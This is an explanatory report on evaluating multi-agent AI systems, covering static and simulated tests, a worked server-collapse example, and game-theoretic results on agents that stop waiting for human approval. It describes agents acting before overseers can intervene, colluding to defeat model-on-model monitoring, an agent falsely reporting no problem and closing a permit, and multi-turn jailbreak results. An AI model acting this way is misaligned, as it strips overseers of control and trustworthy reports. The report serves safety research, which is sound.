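# Safety assessment of AI systems in which several agents and people interact under changing conditions

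## What is being assessed, and how a static safety test works

Assessing the safety of an AI system means finding out whether it will cause harm in use, how often, and under what conditions. For chatbots built on large language models (programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of it), the usual method is to send the model a set of written prompts, read the answers and count the bad ones. Companies now also run software in which a language model executes commands, edits files and sends messages, sometimes for hours, alongside other such programs and the people who supervise them. What this software does depends on what happened earlier, and a test that starts afresh with every prompt leaves out most of that history.

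### Agents, people and context

An agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a system without it is not an agent. Two layers of software surround the model. The harness runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions, returns the results to the model, and can pause for a person's approval. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and access to other services. Words such as "plan" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues mean that the model produces output people would associate with planning if a human had written it, and they make no claim about understanding.

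An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without asking anyone, and its action space is everything its tools and permissions let it do.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. The agents may interact through a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both can change. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents because each has its own context.

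A human in the loop is a person whose input, approval or intervention is part of how the system works. The amount of control this person has varies widely. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) of 204 leaders of large US companies, the most common approach to the risks of agents, at 52%, was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action, so that person may never see the steps behind an output. It is still unusual to let agents decide without human sign-off. According to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a Russian press account of a Tata Consultancy Services study of more than 1,300 executives, 10% of organisations do so in several business functions.

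Context means everything a decision depends on at a given moment: the conversation, memory, the environment, other agents, people and permissions. A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, actions and results in one run.

### Ten servers, three agents and an engineer

For example, a company might run its website on ten servers. A repair agent monitors how quickly each server responds and restarts the slow ones. A traffic agent moves load (visitors' requests) towards the servers that respond well. A third agent tells customers about delays and outages. An on-call engineer can approve an action before it happens or stop one that is under way.

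The repair agent and the traffic agent form a multi-agent system even if they never exchange messages. Both read the response times of the same ten servers and act on those servers, so each agent's actions affect what the other observes. The engineer is also part of the system because some actions require her approval.

Systems of this general kind exist. Reid and colleagues mention Azure's SRE agent, which works across an organisation's infrastructure, and a trial at the telecommunications company Telstra in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware.

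### A static test, step by step

In a static test, the model answers each prompt in a fixed set once, and a grader judges each answer separately. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, point out that whether a test is static does not depend on who grades it. A test is still static if a panel of people grades single answers, while an automated test with realistic simulated users can count as interactive if it captures how a conversation develops and its designers have checked the results against real users.

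A static test of the repair agent would go like this:

1. The testers choose a harm, for instance restarting a server without the approval that company rules require.
2. They write prompts that describe situations in which the harm could occur. One might state that server 4 has taken nine seconds per request for five minutes while the other nine are normal, and ask what the agent will do. The set then stays as it is.
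3. They send each prompt to the model from a clean start and record one answer.
4. A grader marks each answer safe or unsafe. The grader may be an answer key, a person or an automated grader, which is a language model that judges whether a run was safe.
5. They divide the number of unsafe answers by the number of prompts. The result is the failure rate.

If a system gives *k* unsafe answers to *n* prompts, its estimated failure rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Twenty unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts give a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. Zero unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an agent that made 1,000 comparable decisions a day would fail about three times a day.

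These intervals depend on the assumption that the prompts are independent draws from the situations the system will meet. Testers who write their own prompts are not sampling from those situations, so the interval describes only further prompts of the same sort. An agent's decisions are also not independent of each other, since each one follows from the last.

The grader is another weak point. Jackson and Khan, who work on AI evaluation at Canada's Vector Institute, describe a system of three agents that answered questions about Airbnb listings in New York. When asked whether mean prices differed between the city's boroughs, the system fetched each borough's mean and standard deviation but not its number of listings. It then ran a statistical test using the number of boroughs, five, as the sample size. The code ran without error and the answer looked plausible, so a grader that read only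 the answer would have had little reason to fail it. Jackson and Khan therefore required each answer to pass both a machine check of the numbers and a majority vote by three automated graders that each read the whole trajectory.

In another of their experiments, the failure rate depended heavily on what surrounded the prompt. They gave four commercial models examples of reckless financial advice and then asked about unrelated matters, such as a nephew whose throat felt strange after he ate peanuts. In one condition, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) also told the model to prioritise the pattern in the examples. People reviewed 18 answers per model in each condition. Without the extra instruction, three models gave no harmful answers and the fourth gave 6%. With it, the rates were 11%, 67%, 78% and 83%.

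Eighteen answers is a small sample, and most of these models were small and are no longer current, so the percentages should not be applied to today's systems. But a change from none of 18 to 15 of 18 is unlikely to be chance. The questions were identical in both conditions, and a static test would have passed or failed three of the four models depending on one line that an engineer might add to keep an agent consistent. Jackson and Khan also report that their first, automated grading produced substantially different results, so they turned to human reviewers.

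Static tests still work well where the harm lies in the text itself. Ibrahim and colleagues give the examples of toxic and illegal content, where the evaluation is complete once a grader has classified the answer against settled criteria. Static tests are also good for comparing versions of a system. Jackson and Khan run their tests every night to catch damage from a changed prompt, a model update or a new tool. When they swapped in a stronger model and held everything else constant, they could attribute the improvement to the swap. For the server company, a static test is a sensible way to check whether the repair agent would agree to delete customer data if asked.

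However, the fixed set loses value with use. If developers read the failed cases and adjust the agent to pass them, the test begins to measure memorisation. The set also cannot include a failure that nobody had thought of when it was written. Jackson and Khan observe that an agent that drafts emails for a person to check may score the same as one that sends them itself, even though the second agent's bad emails go out unchecked.

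When Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed the field, most safety evaluations graded individual responses to prompts that researchers had written. Tests that used longer conversations or human participants were often red teaming exercises, in which testers assume a malicious user. Their review is now about two years old, and newer benchmarks give agents whole tasks with tools, though many of those tasks are still fixed in advance.

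### What changes while a system runs

A static test holds the context still. In the server company, every part of it moves.

| Part of the context | In a static test | While the ten servers run |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and memory | Empty, or the same for every repetition of a prompt | Records of earlier restarts, notes and messages accumulate over a shift |
| Environment | A description in the prompt | Load and response times change by the minute, partly through the agents' own actions |
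| Agents and people present | One model and a script | Copies of an agent start and stop, and one engineer hands over to another |
| Model, tools and permissions | One version with fixed settings | A supplier updates the model, a tool gains a function, the engineer withdraws permission to restart |

A long interaction can by itself change how an AI system behaves. Reid and colleagues describe agents that lose important context or drift from their task in long interactions, and Jackson and Khan saw their Airbnb system lose track of earlier steps and of the user's intent as its sequences of tool calls got longer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which some behaviours, such as a model expressing human-like desires, sometimes appeared only after several turns of conversation.

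The environment can be in many states. If each of the ten servers is normal, slow or restarting, the servers alone have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states, not counting what each agent remembers or what the engineer is doing. Reid and colleagues note that the possible states of a multi-agent system multiply with the number of agents, and that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. A tester therefore has to both vary runs and repeat them, which can make thorough testing prohibitively expensive.

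Agents and people can join or leave the system without anyone redesigning it. Coding tools already start extra agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. A message that appears to come from a customer may come from the customer's agent, and the company's third agent is then dealing with a program that nobody at the company has tested.

A permission check at the start of a task can go out of date before the task ends. If the engineer withdraws the right to restart servers halfway through a repair, the change has to interrupt the agents already working, as Reid and colleagues stress for long chains of delegation. The action space can also grow during a run. An agent may follow a reference to an outside service, or load instructions from a public marketplace, and so gain abilities that the tested version lacked.

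### Who governs the agents

How much of this a tester can reproduce depends on who controls the system's parts. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, runs the infrastructure they share and can stop any of them. The server company is in this position as long as all three agents are its own.

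Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which the participants or a mediating platform may set. Each organisation governs its own agents and has a limited view of the others. The study's examples include pricing agents that compete in an online marketplace. It also cites agents from the company Pactum, which negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, so using agents on both sides would be a further step.

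In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Some participants may voluntarily adopt common standards, but participants distrust unknown agents by default.

How a system can be tested depends on who controls its agents. A single owner can assemble all its agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, and watch them interact. A member of a federation needs the other members' cooperation to do that. In the open setting, nobody knows in advance which agents will take part, so a tester has to guess.

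An organisation enters a wider setting when it chooses to deploy its agents there, even if the agents are no more capable than before. It can also misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers may look like a case of singular governance until those customers start using their own agents.

### How common multi-agent systems are

Agents in general have spread quickly in large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

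Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but seldom connected them deliberately. Coding tools with worker agents were an exception. Some customer-service systems passed queries from a routing agent to a specialist agent, but often only one agent was active at a time and it received the full original context, which left little room for misunderstanding. The consultations covered a selection of firms and were not meant to be representative.

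Figures from surveys of executives are higher but still below half. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 15% of 501 US business leaders surveyed between April and June had multi-agent deployments that were scaled and orchestrated, while 42% were still testing small numbers of agents. TechInformed reports that in KPMG's global survey from early 2026, 17% of organisations were developing or implementing multi-agent systems and 9% had reached orchestration across workflows.

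The newest figure comes from KPMG's US survey for the third quarter, from September 2026, which puts the share of organisations developing or implementing multi-agent systems at 25%, up from 6% in each of the two previous quarters. Elsewhere on the same page, KPMG says these organisations "have deployed" such systems, which is a stronger claim. The size of the increase is also doubtful. In the second quarter, KPMG counted another 18% in a separate category, for organisations orchestrating several agents across workflows. The two categories together made up 24%, so part of the increase may come from how respondents were sorted.

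Growth still seems likely, since the orchestrating group had doubled from 9% in the first quarter. Respondents to such surveys probably also count simple hand-offs that Reid and colleagues would say pose little multi-agent risk.

Both kinds of evidence can miss agents that nobody meant to connect. Reid and colleagues note that productivity agents working for different people in one organisation may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. An executive who bought two separate assistants would have no reason to report a multi-agent system, even though the company has one as soon as both assistants can edit the same calendar.

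## Why agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together

A company that tests each of its agents separately assumes that if every agent passes, the agents will also be safe as a group. A property is compositional if a group has it whenever all its members do. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) argues that many safety properties are not compositional. A group can lack a property that all its members have, such as accepting human control, and it can have dangerous capabilities that no member has.

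### Inputs that depend on earlier actions

The failure rate from a static test is an average over a fixed set of prompts. In a running system, nobody draws the inputs from that set. Let sₜ be the state of the whole system at step t, including what each agent remembers. The next state is

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, a¹ₜ, …, aᵐₜ, uₜ, eₜ),

where a¹ₜ to aᵐₜ are the actions of the m agents, uₜ is what people do and eₜ is everything that happens outside, such as a rise in visitors. Each agent's next input is the part of sₜ₊₁ that it can observe. If the company replaces one agent, it changes the inputs of all the others, even though it has not touched them.

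Distributional shift is a change in the situations a system encounters after training or testing. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) name the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of this shift. A tester examining one agent alone cannot correct for it, because its size depends on which other agents are present and how they behave.

### How the ten servers collapse

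Suppose the server company's website receives 850 requests a second and each of its ten servers can handle 100. The traffic agent spreads the load evenly. The repair agent restarts any server that has taken at least nine seconds per request for five minutes. It restarts at most one server a minute, and each restart takes ten minutes.

Both agents passed their static tests. When the testers described one slow server among nine normal ones, the repair agent correctly proposed restarting it. When they described a server out of service, the traffic agent correctly moved its load to the others.

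| Servers down | Requests per second on each remaining server | Growth of each queue per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | none |
| 1 | 94 | none |
| 2 | 106 | 6 |
| 3 | 121 | 21 |
| 4 | 142 | 42 |
| 5 | 170 | 70 |

When one server is down, the other nine can handle the load. If two fail at once, each of the remaining eight receives 106 requests a second but can handle only 100. After about two and a half minutes, 900 requests are waiting at each server, so a new request takes nine seconds. Five minutes later, all eight servers meet the condition for a restart.

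The repair agent now restarts the other servers one by one, and each restart increases the load on those still running. The two servers that failed first come back after ten minutes, but by then three others are restarting. Less than fifteen minutes after the original fault, only the first two are running, and each receives 425 requests a second. About a minute later, the repair agent's rule applies to them as well.

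Each agent did what its testers had approved. Even if the engineer had to approve every restart, she might not have prevented the collapse. If she saw the requests one at a time, each would have been for a server that really was slow.

The collapse depends on details that neither test included. If a restart took two minutes, the first two servers would return before the response time reached nine seconds. At 800 requests a second, eight servers would be just enough. The example also assumes that requests queued on a restarting server are lost and that visitors do not try again. In practice, many visitors would try again, which would add to the load.

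If a tester wrote a prompt in which two servers are down and eight are slow, a good model might well answer that more restarts would make things worse. But the tester would have to think of that situation first. The repair agent would also need to know the total load and how many servers are in service, and an agent that monitors response times may receive neither.

### Repetition and correlation

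Even without interactions of this kind, a low failure rate per decision can produce a high failure rate per run. If an agent fails with probability p at each step, the probability of at least one failure in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of failing at least once is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps at 1%, its failure rate would have to be about 0.001% per step.

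The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that failures are independent, and that a single failure is enough to cause the harm, but none of these assumptions is safe. If the agent loses track of its task in long runs, p rises and the formula understates the risk. If failures cluster, so that a few runs contain many and most contain none, the formula overstates it. With an average failure rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one failure in a run could in principle lie anywhere between 0.1% (one run in 1,000 fails at every step and the rest never fail) and 100% (every run contains exactly one failure). People or software may also catch some errors before they cause harm. If each error had an independent 50% chance of being caught, the 63% would fall to 39%.

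Correlation between agents' failures matters when a company relies on several agents to protect against the failure of one. Suppose that ten agents each fail 1% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if their failures are independent, but 1% if their failures are fully correlated.

Real groups of agents lie somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated failure, but even a small correlation makes joint failure much more likely. If ten agents each fail 1% of the time, and one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all ten, they all fail together about 0.01% of the time, which is 10¹⁶ times the rate for independent failures.

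Correlation between agents' failures can lower some risks. The probability that at least one of the ten agents fails is 9.6% if their failures are independent and only 1% if they are fully correlated. A company that can tolerate no failures might therefore prefer identical agents, while one that uses agents as backups or checks for each other needs them to fail at different times. The second company also needs more test runs than the number of agents would suggest, because ten copies of a model do not provide ten independent observations.

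Failures among language-model agents are likely to be correlated. Hammond and colleagues point out that many agents run on a few similar models because training is expensive, and that even different models share much of their training data. Anderson adds shared surroundings as a cause. If something in a codebase triggers bad behaviour, it can affect all the agents working there at once. He therefore recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

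### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. They leave out risks that a single system would pose in essentially the same way.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same objective but choose actions that do not fit together. The server collapse is an example, since both agents were trying to keep the website running. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model to move right for emergency vehicles, following US rules, and another to move left, following Indian rules. Placed in the same driving scenes, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while base models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and the sample is small, but the comparison is useful because each model had learned a rule that was correct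 in its own country.

*Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each assistant serves its user faithfully, but if many do this, nobody can find a table. Aligning each assistant more closely with its own user would not solve this.

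*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want. Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that German petrol stations' margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had apparently adapted to each other at the customers' expense. Collusion also threatens safety designs in which one model checks another, because these designs only work if the two models do not collude.

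More capable models should miscoordinate less, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. Hammond and colleagues do not expect the same improvement for conflict and collusion. In those cases, the agents pursue objectives that conflict with the desired outcome, so greater capability may make the result worse.

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. They do not claim that the list is complete, and the factors overlap. The right-hand column gives examples for the server company.

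| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | The traffic agent knows the total load and the repair agent does not |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections change the whole group | One wrong status report spreads to every agent that reads it |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favour undesirable behaviour | The company keeps whichever repair agent closes the most tickets |
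| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Restarts raise the load, and the load causes more restarts |
| Commitment and trust | Agents or people cannot make believable promises | A customer's agent ignores a promised refund and keeps reopening the complaint |
| Emergent agency | A combination of harmless systems has new goals or capabilities | Agents with limited permissions can together shut down the whole site |
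| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new openings for attackers | A false customer message reaches the repair agent through another agent |

Hammond and colleagues tested how errors accumulate in a network by having GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article using only the new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. A loss of about 6% per rewrite would produce this decline, and a reviewer comparing only consecutive versions might accept a loss that small.

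The classic example of destabilising dynamics is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. Although these algorithms were much simpler than language models, they acted faster than the people who supervised them, and the agents in the server company could do the same on a busy day.

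### When agents stop waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it allows people to oversee it, change it and switch it off. The power to stop agents is of little use if they act before people can decide whether to stop them. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) showed mathematically that agents that would each wait for approval when alone may not wait in a group.

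They start from a single-agent model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act immediately, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Acting has value u for both the person and the agent, and switching off has value 0. The person knows u, but the agent has only an estimate of it, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

If the agent waits, the person approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where β measures how often the person makes mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from acting or switching off. When its estimate follows a normal distribution, this is true exactly if

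|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent therefore waits if it is uncertain enough about the action and the person is reliable enough. With σ = β = 1, it waits whenever μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the worked example by Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table gives the payoff agent 1 expects, then the payoff agent 2 expects.

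| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. The same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 is off. Either agent would therefore pass a corrigibility test if the other were off.

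Suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once it acts, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and only 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Neither can then do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the only one in which each agent picks a single option for certain. Both agents end up with less than they expected when both were waiting. This happens because an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent believes would lose money.

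This problem disappears if the values of the actions add up, so that running both campaigns is worth u₁ + u₂. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does, so it cancels out of the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case a group of any size is corrigible if each member is. But this result can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent with μ = 0.4 behaves as if μ were 0.55. This is over the limit of 0.5, so the agent acts without waiting.

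In the server company, the harm from several actions together can also be greater than the sum of their separate harms. Restarting one server does little harm while nine others work, but the same restart can bring down the website if two others are already out of service.

An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues gives a simpler example in which two countries use AI systems to respond to a cyberattack. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Waiting is the best response to a system that waits, and acting is the best response to one that acts. What the systems do therefore depends on what each predicts the other will do, so testing one system alone cannot show how the two will behave together.

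These results prove that the failure is possible, but they do not show how common it is. The model has two agents, one overseer and a single round of simultaneous choices. The agents cannot communicate or learn, and they calculate expected payoffs exactly, which language models may not do even approximately. The advertising example also starts close to the limit, with 0.49 against 0.48. An agent with μ = 0 would still wait if running both campaigns brought an extra 0.4. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure for many other ways of combining the two values, but leave those results to a longer version of the paper.

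The argument depends on the overseer making mistakes, because a manager who always chose the best available option would give neither agent a reason to act first. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied a game between an attacker and a defending agent in which the person's errors also mattered. The defender typically became more willing to ask a person as its own uncertainty grew, but it never asked a person who was sure to choose the worse option. Results for a single agent are also sensitive to their assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on agents that learn a person's goals while helping, shows that an agent can lose its reason to defer after a small change to any one of three assumptions: that there is only one round, that the person is rational, and that feedback is free.

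### The order in which agents speak

In the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that safety depends mainly on a system's topology, meaning which agents see each other's output, in what order, and how the system combines their decisions.

Bajaj and colleagues kept the agents fixed and changed only how they were connected. Four agents, all using the same model, took the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. They assessed 5,760 invented loan applications, which covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. In the sequential version, each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders. In the parallel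 version, the four agents worked separately and a fifth model acted as judge.

With a small 3-billion-parameter model, the share of approved loans ranged from 67% to more than 95% depending on the order in which the agents went. With a large 70-billion-parameter model, the range was 14 percentage points. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Elsewhere, the paper gives different ranges, 59 points for small models and at least 21 for large ones, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than any of the figures.

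With the larger models, the agents agreed in over 99.9% of cases, and later agents corrected almost no errors. With the small model, they agreed in about 90% of cases, and later agents corrected 20% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, in which later agents adopt the first judgement whether or not it is right. The effect of speaking order supports this interpretation better than the agreement rate does. If changing the first speaker changes the outcome, at least some later agents must be responding to what they read, whereas four copies of one model might agree independently. Experiments with groups of agents measure this conformity more directly.

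The parallel version has no order, so this problem cannot arise, but with the small model as judge, the system approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approval rates were almost equal across demographic groups, so the system would have passed a common fairness test even though it barely separated good risks from bad ones. With the 70-billion-parameter model as judge, it approved 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high scores.

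This last result contradicts part of the paper's thesis. According to the full title, safety does not depend on model scale, but the parallel system failed with a small judge and worked with a large one. A more defensible conclusion is that safety depends on the combination of models and topology, so a test result for one combination does not carry over to another. The study also used synthetic data, a single yes-or-no decision, and models that are several generations old.

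### Testing the whole system as one agent

A company could connect its agents and test them as if they were one large agent. This is sound in principle because the formula for the next state, F, applies to the whole system, and a test that runs the whole system includes every interaction inside it. Anderson notes that one can also regard a swarm of agents as a single agent that is less aligned than its members.

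The approach works well for closed pipelines, such as the loan committee, in which one organisation controls a fixed set of agents that pass work along a known route. Testing every application in every order takes 138,240 runs (5,760 × 24), which is feasible for a system that makes important decisions. If the company then fixes the order, it needs only 5,760 runs. The graders still have to measure the right thing, since the parallel committee with the small judge would pass a test that measured only equality between groups.

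AI companies still rarely publish such tests. According to Anderson, in August 2026 the only multi-agent evaluations in the system cards that accompany new models were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

When agents join or leave a system, earlier test results become weaker evidence of its safety, because the system that runs is no longer the one that was tested. If a system can start any combination of 20 different agents, there are more than a million possible groups, even without counting copies or the order in which agents join. The company can reduce this number by restricting which agents may run together. Otherwise, it has tested only a few groups and has to assume that the others behave similarly.

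Outside parties are harder to include in tests. The server company can test its third agent with simulated customers, but not with its customers' own agents, which may change the next day. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating agents against diverse sets of other agents. The driving experiment suggests that this is better than testing with one familiar partner, but such tests cannot cover agents that do not exist yet.

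A random sample of realistic runs is enough to estimate an average failure rate, even when there are far too many possible runs to test them all. If the repair agent can restart one of ten servers or none each minute, there are 11⁶⁰ possible sequences in an hour, roughly 10⁶². That number is a weaker objection to testing than it first appears, because a sample can work without covering every sequence, just as a poll can work without asking every voter.

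Rare events with severe consequences are hard to catch in testing. Suppose that each of the ten servers fails at random once a month. Two will then fail within five minutes of each other about once every eight years, so a sandbox would need to simulate thousands of ordinary days to show the collapse once. A tester who suspected the problem could switch off two servers and see it in 15 minutes. If one faulty software update can take down two servers together, the eight-year estimate no longer holds, because it assumes that the servers fail independently.

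## What simulated conversations and sandboxes find

Switching off two servers in a sandbox would show what the repair agent does next, but the test would leave out the engineer and the customers. Testers can fill these roles with simulated users, which are language models that play people. Since 2024, researchers have run tens of thousands of such tests and have often judged half or more of the runs unsafe. The rates depend heavily on the simulated user's goal, how many attempts it gets and how the testers grade the result.

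### How a simulated test runs

For the server company, a simulated test of the agent that talks to customers could go like this:

1. The testers write a scenario. It describes the situation (the website has been slow for an hour), the agent's role and the user's goal, such as a refund that company rules do not allow.
2. They give the simulated user this goal and a profile with a name, an occupation and a personality. The agent sees neither the goal nor the profile.
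3. They give the agent mock tools, which respond like the real ones but change nothing outside the test. A mock refund tool returns a confirmation, and no money moves.
4. The user writes a message, and the agent replies or calls a tool. Each action changes the state of the simulated world, so a refund shows up the next time the agent looks at the account. This continues until the conversation ends or reaches a limit on turns.
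5. An automated grader reads the whole trajectory and compares it with a checklist of safe and harmful outcomes, which the agent has not seen.

Unsafe behaviour may appear only late in a run, where a test that grades only the first action would miss it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles building permits for a user in a hurry. The agent checked the records, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still outstanding. It then wrote a summary saying it had found no problem, and closed the permit.

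Testers build mock tools in two ways. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *HAICOSYSTEM*, had a language model make up each tool's response, which let them include tools that have no interface for testing, such as traffic control systems. But the simulated world may then contradict itself, and Zhou and colleagues found critical errors in the tool responses in 6% of the 100 runs they sampled. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, ran working email, payment, messaging, search and code-hosting software in isolated containers, so a program can check afterwards whether an email went out.

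### Benign and malicious users

HAICOSYSTEM dates from 2024, and most of the models it tested, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1, are several generations old. It remains useful because it varied the user as well as the model.

It has 132 scenarios from seven areas of life, including healthcare, finance and education. Zhou and colleagues wrote 21 of them and used GPT-4o to produce the other 111 from earlier datasets, then checked and adjusted those by hand. In one scenario, smoke appears in the kitchen of a smart home and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire. Five simulated users with different profiles went through every scenario with each of 12 models. That makes 660 runs per model and 7,920 in all, although the paper gives the total as 8,700.

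The grader, also GPT-4o, marked each run on five kinds of risk: the dangers on the scenario's checklist, unsafe operation of tools and systems, harmful content, harm to society, and violations of law or rights. A run counted as risky if it failed on any of the five. Overall, 62% of runs were risky, and the rates for individual models ranged from 49% to 71%. Agents failed most often on the scenario's checklist and less often by producing toxic or offensive content, which is the kind of harm static tests measure best.

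Zhou and colleagues chose situations where something could go wrong and gave many users bad intentions, so the 62% does not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

Malicious users got agents to leak sensitive information or take harmful actions. These conversations were up to 46% more likely to turn out risky when the agents had tools, though Llama 3.1 405B did not follow this pattern. Benign users often made the agent safer by supplying missing information when it asked. A static test cannot measure this benefit because it ends before anyone answers the agent's question, such as which account a customer means.

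Some of the failures came from incompetence. An agent that monitored an athlete's health used the heart-rate tool wrongly and missed an abnormal reading. In scenarios that required tools, agents that used them more efficiently tended to be safer, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31). Stronger reasoning did not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 a better reasoner than DeepSeek's R1, but o1 was risky in 47% of runs and R1 in 35%.

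### Whether more turns reveal more harm

Zhou and colleagues also report that their simulated conversations revealed up to three times as many safety risks as a static benchmark with one prompt per test. The comparison used 39 scenarios, all with malicious users and no tools, and the published result is for one model, GPT-4-turbo. The scenarios came from three collections of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

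Zhou and colleagues ran the same scenarios once with a single turn and once with several, so the comparison is like for like in that respect. But the threefold difference is the largest they found. The rate rose for two of the collections but not for the third, WildTeaming, which was released after GPT-4-turbo. They suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model on the two older collections. If so, part of the difference comes from that training, and the gap would have been smaller with a new static benchmark.

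A longer conversation also gives the agent more chances to fail, so the failure rate would rise even if the agent stayed just as careful throughout. The higher figure is still more relevant to a company whose customers have long conversations.

Newer work has the same difficulty with unequal numbers of attempts. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Swiss university EPFL, presents STING, an automated adversary that talks to an agent over several turns. The study used 44 harmful tasks from an existing benchmark, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out.

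| Model | One prompt | Best of up to 5 conversations | Best of up to 10 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose by about a tenth, which is within the margin of error. However, each conversation score is the best of up to ten attempts, while each single-prompt score comes from one attempt.

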